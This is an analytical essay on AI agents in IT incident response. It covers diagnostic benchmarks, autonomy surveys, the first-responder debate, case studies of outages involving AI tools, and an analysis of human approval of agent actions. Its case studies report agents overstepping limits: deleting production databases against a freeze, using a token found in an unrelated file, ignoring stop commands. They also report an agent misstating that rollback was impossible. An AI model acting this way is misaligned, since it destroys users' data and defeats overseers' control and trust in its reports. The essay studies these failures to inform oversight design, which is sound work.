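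When a ticket arrived, the agent had to search the team's runbooks first. It could then read logs and earlier tickets before posting a comment with a likely cause, a confidence level and recommended actions. The median time to that first comment was 36 seconds, and the average cost was just over one cent per incident. In the second phase, another agent reviewed each closed ticket, compared the first comment with what had actually solved the problem, and suggested changes to the runbooks.

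D'Antonio and Xie report that tickets took less time to resolve as the study went on. Their weekly tables do not support this well. Combining the weeks gives these approximate figures:

| | Phase 1 (8 weeks) | Phase 2 (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm tickets | 68 | 135 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Best and worst weekly averages for alarms, in days | 0.7 and 12.9 | 1.0 and 8.8 |
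| Customer tickets | 9 | 20 |
| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Runbook changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The reported improvement starts from the third week, which was the worst of the study for alarms. Times fell after that but rose again in the second phase, when the overall average was slightly higher than in the first. The study had no control group and no measurements from before the agent was introduced, so it cannot show whether the agent affected these times.

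Resolution time was also a poor measure of what the agent does, because saving half an hour of diagnosis barely changes the total when a ticket stays open for four days. D'Antonio and Xie say they wanted to measure time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system did not record it. They also did not measure how often the first comment was right.

The agent's suggested runbook changes had no clear effect either. Engineers made fewer runbook changes per ticket in the second phase, when the agent was suggesting them, than in the first, but they also had twice as many tickets, which left less time for writing.

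After the first phase, the engineers said the agent helped them resolve problems sooner, and after the second they wanted to keep it. But it helped little with undocumented failures. When a faulty internal library caused an incident, the agent found a loosely related runbook and gave generic advice. The on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote a new runbook. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because doing so can reinforce a bad solution.

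### How often agents find the cause

Benchmarks measure accuracy more directly. They give an agent recorded data from failures with known causes, and the agent has to identify the cause. Early scores were low. The best model solved about 11% of the 335 failures in the first version of OpenRCA, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). In *ITBench*, Jha et al. found that agents resolved 11.4% of their benchmark's reliability scenarios.

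Agents have since improved a great deal. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them in October on 90 failures from eight public datasets. The most accurate combination, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model in a general-purpose coding harness, ranked a true cause first in 88.9% of cases, taking under five minutes and costing about 26 cents per case. The same model in another harness took 45 seconds per case and was right 85.6% of the time. The best statistical method was right 38.9% of the time.

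Other current scores are much lower. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, a newer version of ITBench, was 56.2% in late November 2026, up from 47% in May, when Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced the test.

Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Suppose one component caused a failure and an agent names two, with the right one first. Bi and colleagues would count this as correct, but ITBench-AA would give it half marks. If two components were at fault and the agent found only one, ITBench-AA would give it zero. Scoring also makes a large difference within a single test. In *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents found at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases on average across 11 models, but named exactly the right set of causes in only 20.7%.

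An agent can also name the right service without correctly tracing how the fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 investigations of simulated faults. The best agent found the faulty service 90.0% of the time. The study also compared each agent's account of how the fault had spread with a map that people had checked. Even in the cases where the best agent had found the right service, it scored only 0.67 out of 1 for the links between services.

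| Test | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The first answer is a faulty service | 90.0% (best agent) |
| Bi and colleagues | The first answer is a true cause | 88.9% (best agent) |
| ITBench-AA | Every cause named, with marks lost for extra ones | 56.2% (best model) |
| Fang and colleagues | Exactly the right set of causes | 20.7% (average of 11 models) |

The missing links matter to anyone choosing a fix. At the London shop, an agent that named the orders database would have been right by most of these standards. But Helen also had to know that the recommendations service was holding the connections checkout needed, because that was why turning recommendations off would work.

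Agents make some of the same mistakes as people. Lu and colleagues examined 154 failed investigations by one agent running on two different models. In 30% of the failures with one model and 44% with the other, the agent treated silence or missing data as a sign of health. The near-zero reading on the graph of failed payments could easily have led Ruth to make the same mistake. The agent also tended to blame whichever service had the most obvious symptoms, and sometimes kept its first explanation after the evidence contradicted it.

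One failure in Bi and colleagues' study shows how a faulty service that produces no errors can mislead an agent. A shop's inventory service had become unreachable, so the shopping-cart service produced many errors, while inventory produced none because it was no longer receiving requests. Two agents that followed partly fixed procedures wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. A simpler agent that chose its own queries searched the logs, saw that inventory had refused the cart's connections, and found the cause.

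The same pattern appeared across three mid-priced models, on which simple harnesses averaged between 65% and 77%, while agents with diagnostic procedures designed by researchers averaged between 16% and 53%. Engineers' knowledge may still help an agent. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) used the original OpenRCA, where a fully correct answer can require the component, the type of fault and the time it began. They gave their agent rules about which patterns in the data point to which faults, extracted from earlier cases with the help of the correct answers. With these rules, its score on a separate deployment of the same system rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. Removing a fixed five-step procedure did no measurable harm. Teams may therefore do better to write down what they know about their systems and let the agent decide where to look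 first.

Agents that investigate longer do not reliably do better. On ITBench-AA in May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored about 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Lu and colleagues also found that failed investigations ran longer than successful ones. An engineer might reasonably treat an unusually long investigation as a sign that the agent may be failing.

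Weaker models are also inconsistent. Bi and colleagues ran the same coding agent on the same cases three times with a cheaper model, and it scored 62%, 69% and 76%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the agent's scores stayed within about a point of each other.

Real incidents are messier than these tests. Bi and colleagues told each agent when the failure had happened, gave it a list of possible causes, and left out cases where the data contained no evidence of the fault. The agents also never had to work out that they should phone somebody like Tomasz. The studies compare agents only with other software, so they do not show whether an on-call engineer would have done better with the same data.

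### How much autonomy companies allow

Most companies still want a person to start any action. In May 2026, theCUBE Research asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in decisions about computer networks, according to TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma*. Sixty percent combined recommendations with automation that a person triggers, and 28.5% let the AI act autonomously, up from about 20% in earlier rounds. Another 10% used AI only for recommendations, and 1.2% only for alerts.

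These answers concern networks, and "autonomous" could mean anything from restarting one device to rerouting a company's traffic. The move toward autonomous action is still clear, and a lack of trust seems to be the main thing slowing it. When asked about the biggest barrier, 59.7% of respondents chose trust or the time needed to become comfortable with the technology.

### Whether an agent should respond first

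Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies should go much further and make agents the first responders. Agents would investigate every alert, fix what they could and page an engineer only for a novel problem, with the evidence already gathered. Tane is building a company on this idea.

Tane argues that because human attention is scarce and any alarm might wake somebody up, companies set alarms only for fairly serious problems. If an agent can investigate at almost no cost, a company could look into much weaker signals, such as a 3% rise in its slowest response times, before they turn into outages. Tane adds that coding agents now produce changes faster than people can work out which one broke something. With agents investigating, engineers would mostly judge finished work, for example by accepting or rejecting a code change that comes with an explanation of the fault.

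According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the company already has its Claude model check every relevant alert against written criteria and decide whether to page the on-call engineer or let the problem wait until morning. Claude can do harm in this role without changing anything in production, because customers could go without the service all night if it wrongly lets a problem wait.

Tane suggests that sceptical teams pick their noisiest alert, have an agent investigate it every time it fires for two weeks, and count how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent did not. This is a good test of whether an agent can dismiss false alarms. But the noisiest alert is probably one of the least informative about rare, severe incidents, and two weeks may not include any.

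Those incidents worry Lorin Hochstein, who replied in August 2026 in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects some teams to take Tane's advice and agents to fix many problems. To do that, the agents will need permission to change production without asking. Eventually they will meet an incident that is too complex for them. Tane assumes they will then page a person, but Hochstein fears they will keep trying to fix it, make it worse, and bring people in only after several failed attempts. The engineers, who might be out of practice by then, would have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

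Better models might not remove this danger. Hochstein argues that agents need to be complex to handle many kinds of failure, but that this complexity also makes them harder for people to predict. Hochstein's example is a security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals by methods that would be unacceptable from a human colleague, including exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

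Hochstein and Tane mostly disagree about whether an agent will recognise in time that it can't handle an incident. The failed investigations that Lu and colleagues studied give Hochstein some support, since agents can stick to a wrong explanation and do not reliably notice missing evidence. Google partly addresses this problem with a stop button and a rule that AI Operator hands over incidents it cannot explain. However, if a fix fails, AI Operator investigates again and looks for another, which is how Hochstein's scenario begins. A company could reduce the risk by having its agent page an engineer after the first failed fix. That would wake people more often than Tane wants, but they would have only one failed change to deal with.

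## Outages in which an AI tool took part

Hochstein's runaway repair is still a prediction, but AI tools have already played a part in several production failures. Four have enough public detail to examine what a person had authorised, what that person could see, how much time there was to intervene, and which check was missing. The answers are incomplete. Two of the cases rest largely on posts by unhappy customers, and the other two on a company's responses disputing newspaper reports.

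### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that writes software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build a web app on top of a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, and came back to find it had erased the database, according to a press article republished in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

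Lemkin had told the Replit agent not to change any code without permission, according to a Register article kept in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", SFist (2025) reported. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds that Lemkin wrote the main limits in capital letters. But these limits were only written instructions. The agent still had access to the live database, and nothing in Replit's software stopped it from deleting the records of 1,206 executives. Lemkin had no chance to intervene because he did not see the agent's plan before it deleted them.

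Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and had run commands without authorisation. Such an explanation is weak evidence, because the model generates it afterwards from the conversation so far, and it need not match what led to the deletion. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He seems to have believed it, although The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The way to test the agent's claim was to try the rollback anyway, as Ruth tried to buy socks. Lemkin did get the data back.

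Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. According to Tom's Hardware, the company then began separating development databases from production ones.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage that press reports linked to Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of that account, engineers allowed Kiro to make changes, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the whole setup in which a program runs. Deleting and rebuilding one is often a reasonable way to fix a test copy, which holds nothing anyone needs. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild is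 finished.

Amazon called the interruption brief and said that no customers contacted the company about it. It affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer's account the wrong permissions. A spokesperson told The Stack that these permissions were broader than expected and that Kiro, by default, requests authorisation before taking any action. Amazon also called the AI tool's involvement a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

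The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Kiro was able to delete the environment because it had excessive permissions, and Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done so too. But the permissions don't explain why Kiro chose such a drastic fix.

It is also unclear what the engineer had authorised. Somebody must have approved the deletion if Kiro was using its default settings, but Kiro may not have needed approval if somebody had changed them. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", which suggests that nobody approved the deletion. Neither side has said what was on the engineer's screen or how long anyone had to object.

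TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but their output did not go through the usual approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

TechRadar reports that the same sources said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. Huang describes this as a rule that engineers use Amazon's tool for 80% of their weekly work, which would be far more demanding. Even a weekly-use target could encourage people to give an agent work they would otherwise have done themselves, but nothing published connects the target to the decision to use Kiro that day.

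The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon says that is false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened in another part of the company.

### Amazon's shop, March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). In one, on March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. In another, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon lost a reported 6.3 million orders in that outage, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

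CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents in which Amazon staff listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

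Amazon does not say which incident this was. The headline of Roytburg's article links the wiki advice to the shop's crash, but Amazon's statement does not. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details* summarises Business Insider's reporting on internal documents. According to that reporting, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, partly triggered the March 2 incident, while the six-hour outage on March 5 came from a change that somebody deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If that reporting and Amazon's statement are both right, the wiki advice was probably involved in the March 2 incident.

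In the wiki incident, the AI tool only gave advice, so the engineer presumably had time to check it. Amazon has not said what the tool displayed. If it showed the wiki page and the date of the last edit, a sceptical reader could have spotted in a minute that the page was out of date. The engineer would have needed to know that already if the tool gave only a conclusion.

An agent that can only read is not necessarily safe, because a person may trust its wrong conclusion enough to act on it in production. At Amazon, nobody checked the advice against current information, and the company admits that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

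What Amazon changed is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned to have senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies any such rule exists. The internal documents do describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, in which two people must review an engineer's work before any code change, whether or not AI was used. Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI could therefore be correct even if it tightened its reviews considerably.

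### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy for testing. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's flagship model at the time.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the agent tried to fix a mismatch in login credentials by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. The agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data. The agent sent one command, which deleted the production database and its backups in nine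 seconds.

Crane had authorised work on a test copy. The agent's written rules also prohibited certain destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, but Crane describes those rules as "advisory, not enforcing". Crane noticed quickly and was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is a good response time for an on-call engineer, but the command took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to read, understand and stop it.

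A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A program that sent the same request directly to Railway's servers deleted the volume at once, according to Railway's Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway had built the safeguard only into the dashboard, which the agent didn't use. The company has since added the same delay to direct requests.

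Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab of Railway says that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but concedes that the easiest one to create gave more access than the work required.

Many press accounts of what PocketOS lost are out of date. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) therefore describes the data from the intervening months as permanently lost.

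On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has everything back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The agent's command had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's screens, which probably made it harder to work out what was left.

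### Comparing the cases

| | What the person had authorised | What they could see | Time to intervene | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Building an app, followed by a freeze on changes | Only the result, on returning | None | A barrier between the agent and the live database |
| Cost Explorer | Changes by Kiro; unclear whether anyone approved the deletion | Not published | Not published | Review by a second person, and narrower permissions |
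| Amazon's shop (wiki advice) | The engineer acted personally | The tool's advice; unclear whether its source was visible | Probably enough | Comparison with current information, and a limit on the blast radius |
| PocketOS | Routine work on a test copy | Only the result, within ten minutes | Nine seconds | A delay or confirmation before deletion, and a narrower token |

Huang argues that oversight fails in such cases because it operates at the wrong level. People authorise a task in ordinary language, software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. An approval record could list 47 approved operations and give no sign of where the sequence was heading. This is a danger for anyone who approves an agent's work one step at a time, but Huang's examples do not illustrate it well. Deleting a database is a single, recognisable operation. At Replit and PocketOS, no software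 prompted a person to approve the deletion, and one well-placed prompt might have prevented the damage. The case of Amazon's shop may be a better example, since the engineer presumably thought the step was reasonable.

More time would not have been enough without a working way to stop the agent. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. It began deleting messages in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she shut down the program. Her commands, like Lemkin's freeze, were only more text for the model to read. Google's "Red Button" is a much stronger control than such messages.

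These cases don't show how often AI tools cause outages. They became public because customers complained online or employees talked to reporters. Like the incident reports that Nash studied, they leave out the successes. There is also no count of comparable human errors. Amazon's claim that the Cost Explorer failure could have happened through manual action is plausible, but it doesn't show whether agents make such mistakes more or less often than engineers do.

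People also cause large outages without AI. Amazon's shop lost about 50 times as many orders in the March 5 outage as in the one on March 2, and the reported cause of the March 5 outage was a change that skipped the approval process. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* gives an estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. It also describes an AWS outage in October 2025 that affected thousands of customers after a fault in the system that translates web names into addresses. It does not attribute either outage to an AI tool.

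### The outages of November 2026

When several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026, many people suspected AI. Microsoft 365 failed on November 12. The next day, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. By November 17, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had all reported problems. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis of outage data that found this was the worst run of outages since August 2013.

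The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, according to an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its outage. The other published explanations were also ordinary. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. At the FAA, a router installed during a cabling upgrade flooded the air traffic control network, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

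Microsoft's failure closely resembles the one at the London shop. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that a Microsoft executive named three causes. A network fix released in July contained a hidden defect. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, then moved onto the same servers as email, as it was designed to do in some circumstances. Nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason. Microsoft had enough spare capacity to cover that loss alone, but the loss and the Teams traffic together triggered the defect.

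Ordinary automation then spread the damage. As servers failed, software moved their connections to others and overloaded those too, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive. Engineers took about three hours to establish that the main problem was the number of missing servers rather than a surge in traffic. Recovering each server then took five steps, including two restarts.

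AI may have contributed indirectly, through the rush to install security fixes. AI tools are finding far more software flaws than people did before, and attackers may start to exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 dealt with 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 in November 2025. Engineers may break the system if they install a fix without thorough testing, but testing leaves the flaw open for longer. According to Observer's column, the same people are also busy with older projects and new AI ones, often with nobody setting priorities.

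The clearest example is an outage of the NSA's classified network. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the network went down because of patching that followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped find serious flaws. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, AI helped cause the outage without access to the system that failed, by adding to the changes people had to make in a hurry.

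Haste explains Microsoft's outage less well. The company rolled out its faulty fix over several weeks, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft had tested it under heavy load, but mostly on older machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe. Its engineers might still have missed the defect if they had spent much longer on those tests.

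## The argument for keeping a person in the loop

Nobody approved the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, so a natural reaction is to have a person approve everything an agent does in production. Whether that would help depends on several claims that people rarely spell out. In full, the argument is that a person should approve an agent's action because:

1. Agents will make harmful errors that testing misses.
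2. A person can detect some of those errors.
3. The person can detect them in time to act.
4. The person has the power to stop or change the action.
5. Approval costs less than the harm it avoids.

The argument works only if all five premises are true of the same action. They may be true of deleting a database but not of restarting a server, so nobody can settle the argument once for everything AI agents do.

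### Errors that testing misses

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give two reasons why testing before release cannot find every error. Agents are useful because they work out their own steps in situations nobody described in advance, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take. In the PocketOS case, a tester would have had to foresee that an agent with a login problem would search unrelated files for a token. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers, and most companies that use agents cannot afford it.

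Some people think this problem is temporary. As developers get better at alignment (making AI systems do what people actually want), harmful errors may become so rare that nobody needs to watch for them. On this view, the long-term solution is to train models on people's ratings of their answers.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that safety rules require oversight now. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because different users want conflicting things from the same system. Their most interesting reply is that developers may end up training agents to write plans that are easy to approve. This could happen if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, because users tend to prefer fluent, confident answers and tired reviewers approve plans they have not examined.

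The reply about undemonstrated advances will weaken if agents keep improving, and the one about training is a prediction, not a measured effect. A more durable reply is that an aligned agent can still lack knowledge. An agent that shared all of Ruth's goals at the London shop could still have taken the message "payment timed out" at face value. Better models will make many errors rarer, and for some actions the remaining risk may be too small to justify a review, but a company would have to show that for each kind of action.

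### Whether a person can detect them

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this almost directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people who knew Python six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they had rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

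People can catch errors that tests miss, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have. Skill seems to matter more. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

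A much larger test produced a much lower figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the company was arguing for replacing manual approval with this check, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless.

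*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks or conceptual work with no experiment. An engineer would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete their own company's database, but these studies cannot show how much more carefully.

A clearer display may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not noticeably more accurate.

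### What two checks catch together

How much a person adds depends on which errors the person catches as well as how many. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, works out what happens when a person and an AI look for the same hazards. Suppose the person misses 20% of them and the AI misses 40%. If the misses are independent, meaning that a hazard the AI misses is no harder than any other for the person to spot, the share that both miss is:

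0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8%

If the person misses half of what the AI misses, the pair misses 20% (0.40 × 0.50), which is no better than the person alone.

| Out of 100 hazards | Independent misses | Person misses half of what the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone misses | 20 | 20 |
| AI alone misses | 40 | 40 |
| Both miss | 8 | 20 |

In the right-hand column, all 20 of the person's misses are among the AI's 40, so the AI never catches anything that the person would have missed. Ghanem gives a general formula for a program that introduces a flaw and a checker that misses it. Applied to two checkers, it becomes:

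P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(AI misses) + covariance

Covariance measures how much the two misses tend to occur together. It is zero when they are independent and 0.12 in the right-hand column, where 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. It rises when the same hazards are hard for both the person and the AI to catch, for example because both are reading the same broken graph. It can also rise when the person reads the AI's verdict before forming a view.

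Radpour mainly defends using an imperfect AI to check people's work. When a person checks an AI's work instead, the comparison is with the AI alone. Adding the person cuts the number of missed hazards from 40 to 20, even though the person and the AI miss some of the same ones.

These figures apply when someone acts on every AI warning. In the independent case, the AI catches 12 of the 20 hazards that the person misses. If the person dismisses half of those 12 warnings, the pair misses 14% of hazards instead of 8%.

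Anthropic's study gives a rough indication of whether the testers and the automatic check missed dangerous commands independently. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so if the misses had been independent, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the automatic check missed. They refused only 6. Adding the testers to the automatic check would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed from 11.0% to 10.4%. Six is a small number, so the degree of overlap is uncertain, but the testers caught too few dangerous commands to have added much even if the misses had been independent.

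### When a person makes the result worse

An approver can also reject a good plan, which the calculation above leaves out. Enough wrong rejections could make the pair worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

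The result depended heavily on which of them was better. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
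| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is close to an approver's role.

Most of those systems predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. That gave some reason to expect improvement, but it has not appeared so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI,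 and there the combination again did worse (g = −0.35). Results varied widely. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused this.

These averages suggest that approvers make results worse when they second-guess an agent that is better at the job than they are. It is unclear whether incident agents are better than on-call engineers, because the benchmarks of those agents did not test engineers. An average can also hide large differences in how much harm mistakes do. An approver who wrongly rejects ten restarts and correctly stops one deletion has been wrong ten times out of eleven, but the company is probably much better off.

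### Time and power to act

Some actions, such as PocketOS's nine-second deletion, finish before anyone can review them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a human in the loop is often impractical for this reason. Waiting for approval also does harm during an attack or an outage. If a server is sending customers' data to a thief, the thief gets more of it every minute that staff spend looking for an approver.

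Letting the agent act within limits that a person set in advance avoids the delay of waiting for approval. Ghanem calls these limits an "action envelope" and would confine it to reversible actions, with people checking a sample afterwards. This is sensible when speed matters, but it means people no longer approve each action. The argument for a human in the loop therefore fails for urgent actions, which people control through preset limits and later checks instead.

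Many irreversible actions are not urgent, though. Nothing bad would have happened at PocketOS if the deletion had waited until Monday. Software can request approval for such an action and hold it until somebody responds. If an agent requests approval only after doing something irreversible, the person is just being notified and has no control, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

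The system also has to enforce the approver's decision. The Meta researcher told her email agent to wait for approval, but according to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. A more reliable design keeps the list of permitted actions outside the model. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) describes a separate program that checks each proposed action against the agent's permissions, then allows the action, narrows it or sends it to a person.

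Ghanem argues that a person is still needed even when an automatic watchdog can stop an agent, because somebody has to set the watchdog's thresholds and decide whether to trust it. That person does not have to be the one approving individual actions.

### The cost of approval

Reviewing an action takes time, delays good actions and sometimes blocks them. On average, approval is worth this cost if:

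p × d × H > c

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful despite passing the automatic checks, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, H is the loss from the harm, and c is the loss from the review, including delays and wrong refusals.

Suppose one in 200 of an agent's restarts is harmful, each harmful restart costs the London shop £200, and Ruth would catch 40% of them. Reviewing a restart then saves 0.005 × 0.4 × £200, or 40p, on average. If Ruth's time costs £60 an hour, a three-minute review costs £3, so the shop loses money. Now suppose the agent is about to delete old order records. The chances of harm and of Ruth catching it are the same, but a harmful deletion would cost £500,000. A ten-minute review would cost £10 and save £1,000 on average. If Ruth caught only 5% of harmful deletions, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the commands that the automatic check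 had missed, the review would still save £125 on average.

A poor reviewer can therefore be worth having when the stakes are high enough. Companies rarely know p or d, and an agent's accuracy may be a poor guide to how much reviewing it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a person to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

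The calculation also assumes that having an approver changes nothing else. If managers feel safer because Ruth approves deletions, and so put off fixing the backups, her reviews could leave the shop worse off.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, more than half of them proposed or enacted laws. Most of the evidence suggested that people could not do what these policies expected of them. They followed wrong advice from algorithms, and when they overruled an algorithm, they often made the decision worse. Green concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because officials can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

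One of Green's main examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, but judges' discretion did not make the scores more accurate.

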